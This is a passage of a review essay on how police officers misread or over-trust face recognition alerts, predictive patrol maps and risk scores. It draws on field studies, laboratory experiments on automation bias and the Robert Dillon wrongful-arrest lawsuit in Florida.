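### London: officers who acted on the alert

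The field study that best fits the general claim is the first independent review of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live face recognition. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray carried out the review, and the University of Essex's Human Rights Centre published it in July 2019. According to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, they saw a "presumption to intervene" among the officers, who tended to approach the people the system flagged, including people who were not on the watchlist.

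Officially, a human made every decision, but Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes explained in 2021 why this may mean less than it appears to. When an officer spots a wanted man in the street, the officer recognises him and forms any suspicion. With a live alert, the software has already made a suggestion, which the officer interprets and acts on. The three researchers describe the technology as priming the officer. In human-factors terms, the officer still selects the action, but only after the machine has finished the analysis that would normally inform the choice.

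The stop of Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, shows that the presumption can persist despite strong contrary evidence. Thompson was going home from a volunteer shift when the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly matched him to someone on its watchlist. He gave the officers several identity documents showing that he was not that person. Computer Weekly reports that they held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded scans of his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest.

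The officers dealing with Thompson were holding better evidence than the alert, so they could have sorted the matter out without understanding a neural network. Opacity therefore can't fully explain what happened, which looks like a case of automation bias.

An officer can also misread what an alert means when the match is correct, for example by assuming that a missing child is a dangerous suspect. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists have included people wanted on arrest warrants, missing children, people who might be at risk, and people banned from the Notting Hill Carnival. Senior officers from London and South Wales told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that they choose images by the category of crime attached to them, without assessing the threat each person poses in context.

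An alert also carries less legal weight than an officer might assume. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in 2025 that a match alert alone does not give police in England and Wales the reasonable suspicion they need to detain somebody. Officers can question the person, who doesn't have to answer.

The London observers watched officers at work, which is better than asking them about it afterwards, but they had no comparison group. Officers may be just as ready to stop somebody when a colleague radios a description. In that case, the presumption would be a general habit of policing that live face recognition only triggers more often. The trials were also an early use of technology that the force now says is extremely accurate. If that is true, acting on an alert has become more sensible since 2019, and by Bainbridge's reasoning the occasional false alert has become harder to notice.

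### Philadelphia and Britain: officers who doubted the map

Researchers who have spent time with officers whose patrols are directed by forecasting software mostly report that the officers don't believe it. If misreading always grew with automation, officers should do worst with these forecasts, because the software both analyses the crime data and selects where a car should go, without showing the officer how.

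*Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) draws on fieldwork during a randomised experiment in Philadelphia. The police department assigned some marked and some unmarked cars to small squares of the city where a program predicted crime. Researchers rode in the cars, took notes and talked to the officers and their supervisors.

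The officers complained that the squares were in the wrong place, covered the wrong times, or did not change when crime moved. They felt that the software took no account of knowledge they had spent years acquiring. The assignment could also keep them from backing up colleagues and taking their fair share of emergency calls, and some worried about what the rest of the shift would think of them. Some officers, though, said the predictions had deepened their own knowledge of the area.

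Ratcliffe and colleagues illustrate what the software misses with street corners that have an all-night takeaway and a bus stop nearby. A program may treat these corners as alike, but an officer who works there knows who waits for which bus, and when, and can check the forecast against that knowledge. An officer with a live face alert usually has only two pictures of a stranger to compare.

Officers can also misread a program's output by wrongly dismissing it. Suppose burglary is five times as likely in one square as in the average square. There will still be no burglary there on most nights. An officer who decides after a few quiet shifts that the program doesn't work has mistaken a higher likelihood of burglary for a prediction that one would happen. Babuta and Oswald cite British field trials in which mapping software was about twice as likely as analysts who picked hotspots by hand to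 predict the location of future crime.

However, an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee less crime. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that evaluations of tools such as PredPol have not shown that these tools prevent crime. So an officer who says "this doesn't work" could be right that the patrols don't reduce crime, even if the forecast is accurate.

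British officers have been sceptical for a different reason. Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, studied UK police organisations that were helping to design and test forecasting software. The title refers to the hope that officers would follow an app's directions on where to patrol, much as Uber drivers do when collecting passengers. Many of the officers were sceptical of the forecasts because they knew in some detail about the errors and biases in the software's input data, and a few were reluctant to use the forecasts as instructed.

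These officers knew how police record crime, so they knew what was wrong with the input without having to see inside the algorithm. Someone who knows that half the burglaries on an estate go unreported has good reason to distrust a burglary map, however it was calculated. But people who help test a product hear more about its faults than colleagues who receive it later. Babuta and Oswald found that British forces often ran a short trial and stopped there, so many of those colleagues never received the product.

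### Analysts who rewrote the forecast

Sometimes an opaque forecast never reaches the patrol officer in its original form. *Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) summarises research by Waardenburg and colleagues on intelligence analysts in the Dutch police. Managers expected the analysts to explain why an area deserved attention, but the automated predictions included no explanation they could pass on. The analysts ended up curating the predictions and largely abandoning them.

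In this case, the less people understood the output, the less they used it, which is the opposite of over-trust. This also created a new way to misread, because what the analysts sent on was partly, perhaps mostly, their own judgement. A patrol officer who believed a computer had produced it would have been wrong about its source, with little chance of finding out.

Egbert and Leese found analysts elsewhere who adjusted settings, corrected inputs and overruled results they thought were wrong. Marciniak cites other researchers who found that some staff who supervise offenders used their discretion over what to enter so that the risk score matched what they already believed.

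Some of them did this to prevent what they saw as racial bias in the assessment, and their judgement may well have been better than the tool's. But anyone who reads the file later will see a professional opinion and a risk score that agree, and these will look like two pieces of evidence even though one is largely a copy of the other.

### An English force that explained its scores

Marciniak's own study partly tests the part of the claim about opacity, because the police force had made some effort to explain its system. The mid-sized English force had used automatic risk scores continuously since 2016. The software multiplies two numbers, one for how likely a person is to reoffend and one for how much harm their recorded offences have done. To calculate the harm score, it gives each type of crime a weight, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary, and adds up the weights for all the person's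 recorded offences.

An officer can easily misread a product like this as a ranking of who is most likely to reoffend. Suppose one man has a single burglary on his record and a reoffending value of 0.9, and another has a single murder and a value of 0.4 (both values are invented). The burglar's total is 36 and the murderer's is 40, so the murderer ranks higher even though he is less than half as likely to offend again.

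This force's software was fairly sophisticated, using machine learning to grade everybody in the police database, but the seven officers Marciniak interviewed in 2018 did not simply do as it suggested. They filtered the list by their own criteria, questioned individual scores, and defended priorities that the scores did not reflect. Officers in the force could see both parts of the score, a number showing how recent the harm was, the person's case files, and a spreadsheet that explained the calculation.

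This is what we would expect if understanding protects against misreading, but the evidence is thin. The interviewees came from a list of "power users" supplied by the manager responsible for getting officers to adopt the system. They were probably more enthusiastic about the system than their colleagues, and they certainly knew more about it. Someone who glances at the total between phone calls may read it quite differently.

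The interviews also showed that officers feared being blamed if they had not used the scores and something then went wrong, so they might follow a score without believing it. An officer who visits a man with a high score to avoid blame hasn't misread anything. But a researcher who only counted how often officers follow the system couldn't distinguish this officer from one who thinks the score is infallible. High compliance is therefore weak evidence of over-trust unless someone also asks the officers why they complied.

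The risk of misreading may increase with rank. The scores became central to meetings about resources, where senior officers with less direct contact with the field used them as a reference point. A score that looks odd to a neighbourhood sergeant who knows the man will not look odd to someone who knows only his place on a list.

Officers with very little time may also see a grade. Babuta and Oswald describe an app in Avon and Somerset that lets neighbourhood officers look up the risk profile of any registered offender in the area. The profiles are recalculated every day. Babuta and Oswald warn that a tool can be accurate for a large group but very inaccurate for particular people within it, and that reports of overall accuracy often leave out the margin of error on individual predictions.

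Police are fairly often wary of such tools. Jorgensen and colleagues cite interviews with 40 people working for Police Scotland, who disliked both risk prediction and face recognition. They also ran a workshop in which 15 police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics discussed possible uses of AI in mixed groups. All four groups that assessed risk prediction for individuals called it unacceptable. The three that assessed live face recognition rated it a medium risk, to be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Most participants were already involved in racial equality work, so they don't represent police in general. People may also be more careful in a workshop than when a suspect is walking away.

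### Time, knowledge and blame

In these studies, misreading did not consistently grow as more of the process was automated. A program that assigns patrols automates more of the decision than a live facial recognition alert does, yet officers in Philadelphia disputed the program's assignments while officers in London acted on the alerts. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in different countries and asked different questions. Still, if misreading depended only on the degree of automation, we would expect something closer to the reverse.

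The Philadelphia officers could check the system's output against their knowledge of the area and had a whole shift to form a view, while the London officers had a few seconds to judge a face they had never seen before. This difference better fits a narrower claim, that people are more likely to miss a machine's mistake when the machine proposes an action instead of only supplying information, and when they have little time or knowledge of their own to test the proposal. The experiments lend some support to the part about proposing an action, but their settings were far from policing. The part about time and knowledge is an inference from field studies that were not designed to measure either.

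The part of the claim about opacity gets the direction of the effect wrong in some cases, so narrowing it is not enough. Officers need to know what would make an output wrong to judge when to trust it and when to ignore it. Without that knowledge, they are likely to settle on a habit, which may be to act on every output or to ignore them all.

Blame probably strongly influences whether officers get into the habit of always acting on a system's output or never bothering. An officer who ignores a box on a map will seldom hear about it again, but one who ignores an alert and lets a wanted man walk past may have to explain it to a superior. Either habit harms someone other than the officer. Always acting harms people like Thompson, and never acting can harm the victim of a man whose high score was correct.

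## How well do people check a machine's answer in experiments?

Experimenters can measure how a machine's answer affects people's judgment, because they can show the same two photographs to different people and change only the answer. They also know whether the photographs show the same person, so they can count the mistakes. Someone watching London officers act on an alert can't tell how the officers would have judged the same face without it.

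Most of this research uses faces. People recognise their friends even in bad photographs but are poor at comparing strangers. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) puts the usual error rate at 10% to 20% of pairs when the photographs are good, and above 30% when they vary as much as they do in practice. It cites a study in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%.

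Picking a face out of a candidate list is harder, because the software fills the list with lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Each list held the eight stored faces most similar to the applicant's. People made mistakes on more than half of the adult lists and more than 60% of the child lists. According to Carragher and Hancock, participants found the right face only 45% of the time when it was on the list, and correctly rejected the list 45% of the time when it wasn't. Heyer and colleagues later found that both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the list got longer.

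So a person who reviews a police search by eye is a weak check even before the machine's answer has any influence.

### Random scores and random biographies

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested whether the details a system displays next to a face change how people see the face. They recruited 149 American adults online to act as face examiners. In each of two tasks, participants compared a real surveillance picture of a suspect with three candidates. The researchers had found the candidates by reverse image search but presented them as the results of a face recognition program. All three were presumably innocent.

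In one task, the candidates came with "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, one candidate had past convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the crime, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The scores and biographical details were randomly assigned to the faces. Participants rated each face's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then picked a culprit or answered "none of them".

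| Detail shown with the face | Average similarity rating | Share of all picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores affected how similar people rated the faces, accounting for about 10% of the variation in ratings after setting aside differences between participants (partial eta squared = 0.10). But they made little difference to whom people picked. The 110 people who named a culprit spread their choices almost evenly over the three scores (Cramér's V = 0.03, where 0 means a perfectly even spread).

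The biographies did roughly the reverse. Their overall effect on the ratings was small (a partial eta squared of 0.02) and narrowly missed statistical significance, although participants rated the man with convictions as significantly more like the suspect than the Coast Guard veteran. The effect on picks was much larger, with a V of 0.38. About half of the 84 people who picked someone in this task picked the man with convictions.

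According to the paper's discussion, both kinds of bias impeded attempts to identify the culprit, but the results for the scores don't support so strong a claim. But 110 picks are also too few to rule out a modest effect. The true share of picks for a face with a score of 98 could plausibly be from about 26% to 43%.

It's also hard to say why the biographies influenced participants more than the scores did. The faces were all White in the score task and all Black in the biography task, and most participants were White, so the cause could be the type of information or the difficulty of judging faces of another race. Participants also paid poor attention, with only 21 of the 149 making fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had just seen. Stewart and Kukucka kept everyone in the analysis instead of changing their exclusion rule afterwards, and they argue that inattention probably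 made the effects look smaller than they are.

When the culprit wasn't on the list, 74% of participants still picked someone in the score task, and 57% did in the biography task.

### Labels on pairs of faces

Many systems report a match instead of only giving a similarity score for the reader to interpret. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with labels of this kind on the screen. The labels were right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20%, and "unresolved" on the rest. In all three experiments, people did worse on the pairs with wrong labels. The labels had an effect even when the researchers told people to ignore them. After a round in which every label was right, people relied on the labels more and made more errors when wrong ones appeared.

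Wrong labels might mislead people by drawing their attention away from the faces, or by changing how much resemblance they require before calling two faces a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper questionnaire with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and analysed the answers of the 343 who had also passed a check with celebrity photographs. Some saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" on each page, and the researchers attributed the label to either a computer or a human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the people in these groups and "different people" for the other half, so half of the labels were wrong.

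Howard and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to give a particular answer. Let H be the proportion of same-person pairs that people correctly call "same", and F the proportion of different-person pairs that they wrongly call "same". The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell) curve. Then:

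- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F). It is 0 for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the pairs apart.
- Criterion, c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]. A lower value means that people need less resemblance to answer "same".

| Label | Same person, correctly called "same" (H) | Different people, wrongly called "same" (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
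| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

For the "same person" label, z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67, which gives a d′ of about 1.25 and a c of about 0.05. The differences in d′ are small enough to be chance, but the difference in c between the two labels is not. People with labels could still tell the faces apart about as well as people without them, so distraction is an unlikely explanation. The labels changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces a match, much as a police force changes that standard when it lowers the threshold on its software.

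If this is right, telling officers to look harder won't help much, because they may already be looking hard and accepting a weaker resemblance than they would have without the label.

When the faces belonged to different people but the label was "same person", participants still rejected the match about three times out of four. Howard and colleagues describe the shift in answers as a full step on their seven-point scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain", but this applies to the middle of the scale, and the average answer moved by 0.39 of a step.

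The label also had the same effect whether people thought it came from a computer or a human, although more of them distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than distrusted computers' (8%).

People are more influenced by an algorithm's answer when faces are harder to see. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which masks made people less accurate and more dependent on the algorithm's answer, but no less confident. An officer working from a poor CCTV still could likewise rely more on the software without realising it.

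### People who overrule a better machine

Labels that are wrong half the time, or even one time in five, don't represent modern software well. Carragher and Hancock therefore based their labels on a real face recognition system. They recruited people in Britain online for five experiments. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the system's answer on the screen. Control groups judged the second set without help and didn't improve. Half of the pairs showed the same person. The system got every pair right, so the researchers changed some of its answers to wrong ones, usually for the pairs closest to its threshold.

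| System's answers | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Verdict, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Verdict, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor system, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor system, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
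| Errors only on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors only on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

A good system helped in every experiment, but people using it never did as well on average as the system alone. In the experiment in the first row, someone who copied all the machine's answers would have made 2 mistakes in 84 pairs. The average participant made about 14, despite knowing that the system was right 97.6% of the time.

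People overruled many of the system's correct answers and accepted some of its errors. In the first experiment, a wrong label lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the faces belonged to different people and by about 5 points when they belonged to the same person, compared with accuracy on the same pairs without help. These figures come from only four pairs.

Carragher and Hancock expected people to beat the system in the second-last row, because its errors were on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Most participants should have spotted those errors and trusted the system on the rest. But accuracy on those easy pairs fell when the label was wrong, and the group again did worse than the system alone.

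More encouragingly, the poor system, which was barely better than chance, did not detectably worsen people's performance, even when they had been told only that it was right on "most" trials. They seem to have worked out that it was unreliable. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people judge a system by the mistakes they can see. But this would help a detective little when searching a gallery of millions, because the wrong candidates at the top of the list look like the person being sought.

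Software and people tend to struggle with the same faces. For pairs of photos showing the same person, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with the similarity scores from the system Carragher and Hancock used, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. For pairs showing different people, the correlation was −0.27, so people were somewhat more likely to mistake two people for one when the software rated them as similar. A detective's agreement with a match is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the resemblance that produced the match may also have persuaded the detective.

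### A score or a verdict

Showing a system's score along with its verdict might help people decide when to defer, since the score can indicate how close the call was. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, adding a score did not produce a statistically reliable gain in accuracy. But participants could answer only "same" or "different", so the experiments may have missed a change in how sure they were.

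Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed Londoners 160 pairs of male faces. Only 16 pairs (10%) showed different people, to reflect how rare impostors are at a border. Participants judged each pair on a six-point scale that also recorded their confidence, first without help and then with the output of a real face recognition system, which was right every time. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

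The two groups were equally good at telling the pairs apart, and both improved with help. Nobody reached 100%, although copying the machine would have been enough. The groups differed in how they used the help:

- People who saw scores changed their confidence a lot when the score was far from the threshold and little when it was close. The correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68 for pairs showing the same person and 0.63 for the others.
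- People who saw only verdicts changed their confidence by about the same amount whether the system had found the pair easy or nearly got it wrong.
- The verdict group was also more inclined to answer "match", and so missed more of the impostors.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that a score is better than a bare verdict where impostors are rare. That seems right, but the evidence that scores and verdicts differ in how readily they lead people to answer "match" is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested scores and verdicts in separate experiments, one after the other, and did not assign people to them at random. In a later experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs with no machine at all, and their tendency to answer "match" did not differ significantly from the verdict group's. So the verdicts may not have created the bias. People may have got used to answering "match" because most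 pairs did match, and seeing scores may have reduced this habit.

Mueller's scores helped because they were accurate and came with an explained threshold. Stewart and Kukucka's scores were random, so they distorted people's ratings. A police score can be anywhere between accurate and random, depending on the probe image.

People miss more impostors when impostors are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only one in ten was. An officer working with live alerts that are almost always right also sees few mismatches, while a detective with a candidate list has the opposite problem because nearly every face on it is wrong.

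### Trained examiners

Some professionals do better than online volunteers, but job title doesn't reliably predict performance. White and colleagues gave their candidate lists to passport officers who used the system in their daily work, and the officers did no better than students.

Forensic face examiners, who specialise in detailed comparison, do better than students but still make many errors. In the candidate-list test reported in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), examiners got 69% of the lists right and students 46%. Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, got 76% right, but there were only seven of them and the difference from the examiners could be due to chance.

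People who are accurate can still be easy to influence. The best evidence comes from fingerprints, where examiners likewise search a database and review a ranked list. According to Stewart and Kukucka's summary, Dror and colleagues (2012) shuffled the search results before passing them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Its position on the list influenced them even though they had no score to misread.

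In 2006, Dror and Charlton showed fingerprint examiners pairs of prints they had judged before, this time with a story that the suspect had confessed or had a solid alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared how easily forensic experts and novices are biased. In that study, by van den Eeden and colleagues (2019), misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as undergraduates. The experiment used a mock crime scene, so it doesn't show that face examiners would react the same way.

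Professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which protects against false identifications. But many people who run face searches for the authorities aren't examiners. A 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which Stewart and Kukucka cite, found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it, and that untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

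### Automation bias or selective adherence?

The face experiments suggest that people lean towards the machine's answer, whatever it is. Research on public officials has produced a rival account called selective adherence, in which people follow a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe.

In the most relevant study, *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed serving Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations matched the officers' intuitive judgement and others went against it. Officers trusted and followed the ones that matched. The Philadelphia officers similarly disputed the forecasts when they thought the squares were in the wrong place.

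In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three Dutch experiments, none of which found automation bias. Two of the experiments also tested for selective adherence. In one, people followed advice more readily if it agreed with a stereotype about a group. The other, which was the last of the three and used civil servants, found no such effect. It took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

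Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with the same advice from a human expert, so in their experiments automation bias means giving advice extra weight because a machine produced it. By that standard, Howard and colleagues didn't find automation bias either, since labels from humans and computers had the same effect. But Howard's volunteers accepted more false matches when the label was "same person", so some of them did show automation bias if it means following a machine's answer against the evidence.

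This distinction matters for preventing wrongful arrests. If people give weight to any earlier answer, a mistaken colleague who sends over a photograph and a name could do as much damage as the software.

The two accounts also apply to different situations. Selective adherence requires a prior belief, which the officers in Philadelphia had about their streets but the officers in London lacked about a stranger's face. When people have no firm view, they can rely on the machine's answer instead. Carragher and Hancock's results fit this explanation, because labels influenced people's answers most on the pairs they found hardest, improving accuracy when the label was right and reducing it when the label was wrong. On easier pairs, people relied more on their own opinion.

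Unlike the volunteers, a detective may already suspect someone, and seeing that person's face on the candidate list can seem to confirm the suspicion. The nearest equivalent is the man with past convictions in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, who received half of the picks. Nobody has yet tested how people respond when a machine's answer supports or contradicts a real prior suspicion.

Selective adherence isn't always a mistake. Suppose an officer has to choose between two streets and is 80% sure, with good reason, that the first needs a patrol more. The officer then consults a tool that is right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of the officer's. If the tool agrees, the officer's confidence should rise to about 90%, and if it disagrees, it should fall to about 63%, which still favors the first street. An ideal reasoner would therefore follow the tool when it agreed and overrule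 it when it disagreed, as a biased officer would.

An officer who started out only 60% sure should switch when the tool disagrees. A researcher can't tell sound judgement from prejudice without knowing how often the officers and the tool are right, and a study of which advice officers follow doesn't measure that.

If officers show selective adherence, even a fair or accurate tool will not correct their mistaken beliefs. When they discard the recommendations they disagree with, the tool changes few decisions and mostly makes them surer of the ones they would have made anyway.

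### Do explanations help?

In the same experiment, Selten and colleagues gave officers an explanation with some recommendations but not others. The explanations had no effect on how much officers trusted the advice, although explaining outputs is a common proposal for making opaque systems safer.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, where seeing more of the machine's reasoning did help. Perhaps an explanation helps when users can check it against something in front of them, but this is only a guess because the two studies differed in so many other ways.

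An explanation helps if people accept more of the machine's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Measuring trust alone doesn't show this. A good explanation of a bad recommendation should lower trust, and average trust could stay the same while people get better at judging both right and wrong answers.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested a very simple kind of transparency, telling people how accurate the system was, and measured right and wrong answers separately. Their 94 participants, recruited through German universities, judged 192 pairs of male faces in four blocks. One block had no machine help. In the other three, participants believed they were using systems with 95%, 70% or unknown accuracy, but the system was always the same and was right on about 93% of pairs.

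The stated accuracy made no significant difference to overall performance, but people were better at accepting correct answers and worse at catching errors when they believed the system was 95% accurate than when they believed it was 70% accurate. With the lower figure, their odds of answering correctly were about 17% lower when the system was right and about 44% higher when it was wrong. Each participant saw only 10 or 11 wrong answers, so the 44% estimate is imprecise.

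This is awkward for police forces that want to be open about their software. An officer who believes a headline accuracy figure will be right more often overall if the figure is true, but will also be less likely to notice the rare case in which the machine has picked the wrong person.

### From the laboratory to a police station

Apart from Selten's study, these experiments rarely involved police officers. The typical participant was a student or an online volunteer paid a few pounds or dollars. That may matter little for skill, given how poorly passport officers did, but it may matter a good deal for motivation, because volunteers have no reason to fear the consequences of a mistake. Mueller and colleagues think that officials who know the consequences of missing a false passport might be less inclined to let people through. Fear of blame could have the opposite effect on police, making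 them more likely to act on weak matches.

Most participants also had no time limit, so the experiments are weak evidence of how well officers check a live alert when they have to act within seconds.

The error rates used in these experiments are another weakness. When labels are wrong on 20% or 50% of trials, researchers get plenty of mistakes to study, but participants also learn to be wary. Carragher and Hancock note that the European border agency requires automated gates to accept the wrong person less than 0.1% of the time. To study errors that rare, each participant would have to judge thousands of pairs. At the other extreme, Stewart and Kukucka never included the real culprit, so their results can't show how often scores or biographies would have led people to him.

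Stewart and Kukucka used real surveillance pictures, but the larger studies of machine help used fairly clear, front-facing photographs, which are better than typical probe images. The mask experiment suggests that people would depend on the software more with typical images.

Above all, nearly everyone in the face experiments had to decide by looking. A detective can find out where the suspect was at the time, which is much more useful. Stewart and Kukucka's study came closest to testing this, because one of its candidates was in prison when the robbery happened. The screen gave participants the information they needed to rule him out, but 22 of the 84 people who named a culprit in that task named him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of them noticed that he had been in prison but missed when.

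## How does one misread result pass from officer to officer and into court?

Scott O'Connell, a police officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked for an arrest warrant seven and a half months after receiving a face match. By then, according to the lawsuit that followed, the suspect had denied the crime, a check of number plates had come back negative, and a witness had described the culprit as a local regular. O'Connell asked for the warrant anyway, and a deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away.

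Most public information about the case comes from Dillon's side. The *First Amended Complaint*, which his lawyers filed in July 2026, contains allegations, not findings. The lawyers make some of them "upon information and belief", meaning they think these are true but lack direct proof. Below, "the lawyers believe" marks those allegations.

### A photograph of a screen

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and rang her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer watched the restaurant's surveillance video and attached two phone photographs to his report. The lawyers believe he photographed the computer screen instead of getting a copy of the video.

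Photographing a screen loses detail and adds glare. The man's face was also partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. According to American forensic guidance cited in the complaint, face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and 64 is enough only in ideal conditions. The lawyers believe these pictures fell below the minimum standard, but they give no measurement.

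The officer at the restaurant could have asked for the video file. O'Connell, who took over the case a week after the incident, had the footage, according to the complaint. But the lawyers believe he sent the phone photographs to neighbouring agencies when he asked for help identifying the man. Anyone who received them could not search the video for a frame in which the man faced the camera.

### "93% match"

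Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, ran the pictures through a face recognition system and emailed O'Connell on 15 December. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photos had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers attribute this wording to Walters, but the complaint quotes O'Connell's notes, not the email, so O'Connell may have shortened what Walters wrote.

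The 93% score did not measure the chance that Dillon was the man, and O'Connell apparently had no other information to help him interpret it. The lawyers believe Walters left out how many candidates the search returned, how the others scored, how poor the pictures were, and the usual warning that a result is only an investigative lead. If O'Connell had seen five other men with scores of 92, for example, he would have had good reason to doubt the first name. Walters or a supervisor could have noticed the omissions before the email went out. O'Connell could have discovered them by asking for the full list, but the lawyers have seen no sign that he asked.

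It isn't clear which database produced the match. The ACLU, which represents Dillon, identified it in the press release *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) as Florida's statewide system, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs. The amended complaint no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant and mentions only "an FRT database" (facial recognition technology).

The Jacksonville office had sent detectives a single candidate before. In 2015, one of its analysts gave them Willie Allen Lynch's photograph and criminal history, identifying him as the likely culprit in a fifty-dollar crack cocaine deal, although the software had rated the match as low confidence. The detectives later conceded that they had not received photographs of the other candidates. The analyst testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. Lynch maintained that the match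 was false.

### A denial that never reached the file

O'Connell called Dillon on the afternoon the email arrived. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell said he was looking at the mugshot and the surveillance footage and was convinced that Dillon was the man. Dillon answered that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose.

O'Connell could have looked for the scar in the video. If the picture was too poor to show whether the man had one, it was also a poor basis for a face match. According to the complaint, O'Connell did not check for the scar or record the call in the case file, so anyone who read the file later would not know about Dillon's denial.

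Dillon then rang his local police, where an employee told him the call sounded like a hoax. He also rang the Jacksonville Beach police, and someone there said it sounded like a scam. He heard nothing more for eight months.

### The line-up

On 10 January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Nobody showed the photographs to the girl.

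The manager had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, and more than two months had passed. But she knew him as a regular customer, which would normally make her a better witness.

The manager's claim that the culprit was a regular at the McDonald's should also have cleared Dillon, because a man who lives more than 300 miles away is very unlikely to be one. Either she was right and had almost certainly picked the wrong photograph, or she was wrong and police had much less reason to trust her memory of the culprit's face.

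O'Connell could have noticed the conflict, since he had taken her statement and knew where Dillon lived. His department's written policy may have made the conflict easier to miss. The policy called face recognition results "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to act on the agency's own determination of identity, but it did not say what counted as such a determination, so an officer could easily think that a successful line-up did.

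### Why the pick added so little

A line-up works as a test because an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the other people in it do. Police can reasonably expect this when they suspect someone because of a fingerprint or a tip, which have nothing to do with his face. The expectation fails after a face search, because police then suspect him for his resemblance to the culprit.

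Police then add photographs of fillers, people they know to be innocent. According to the complaint, the fillers resembled Dillon, not the man in the video. If so, they probably looked less like the culprit than Dillon did, because they only resembled someone who resembled the culprit.

Suppose a suspect found through a face search has a 10% chance of being guilty, and witnesses pick guilty suspects from a line-up 60% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 100 suspects would be guilty, and witnesses would pick 60 of them. The value of a pick as evidence then depends on how often witnesses pick the 900 innocent suspects.

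| | Ordinary innocent suspect | Innocent lookalike |
|---|---|---|
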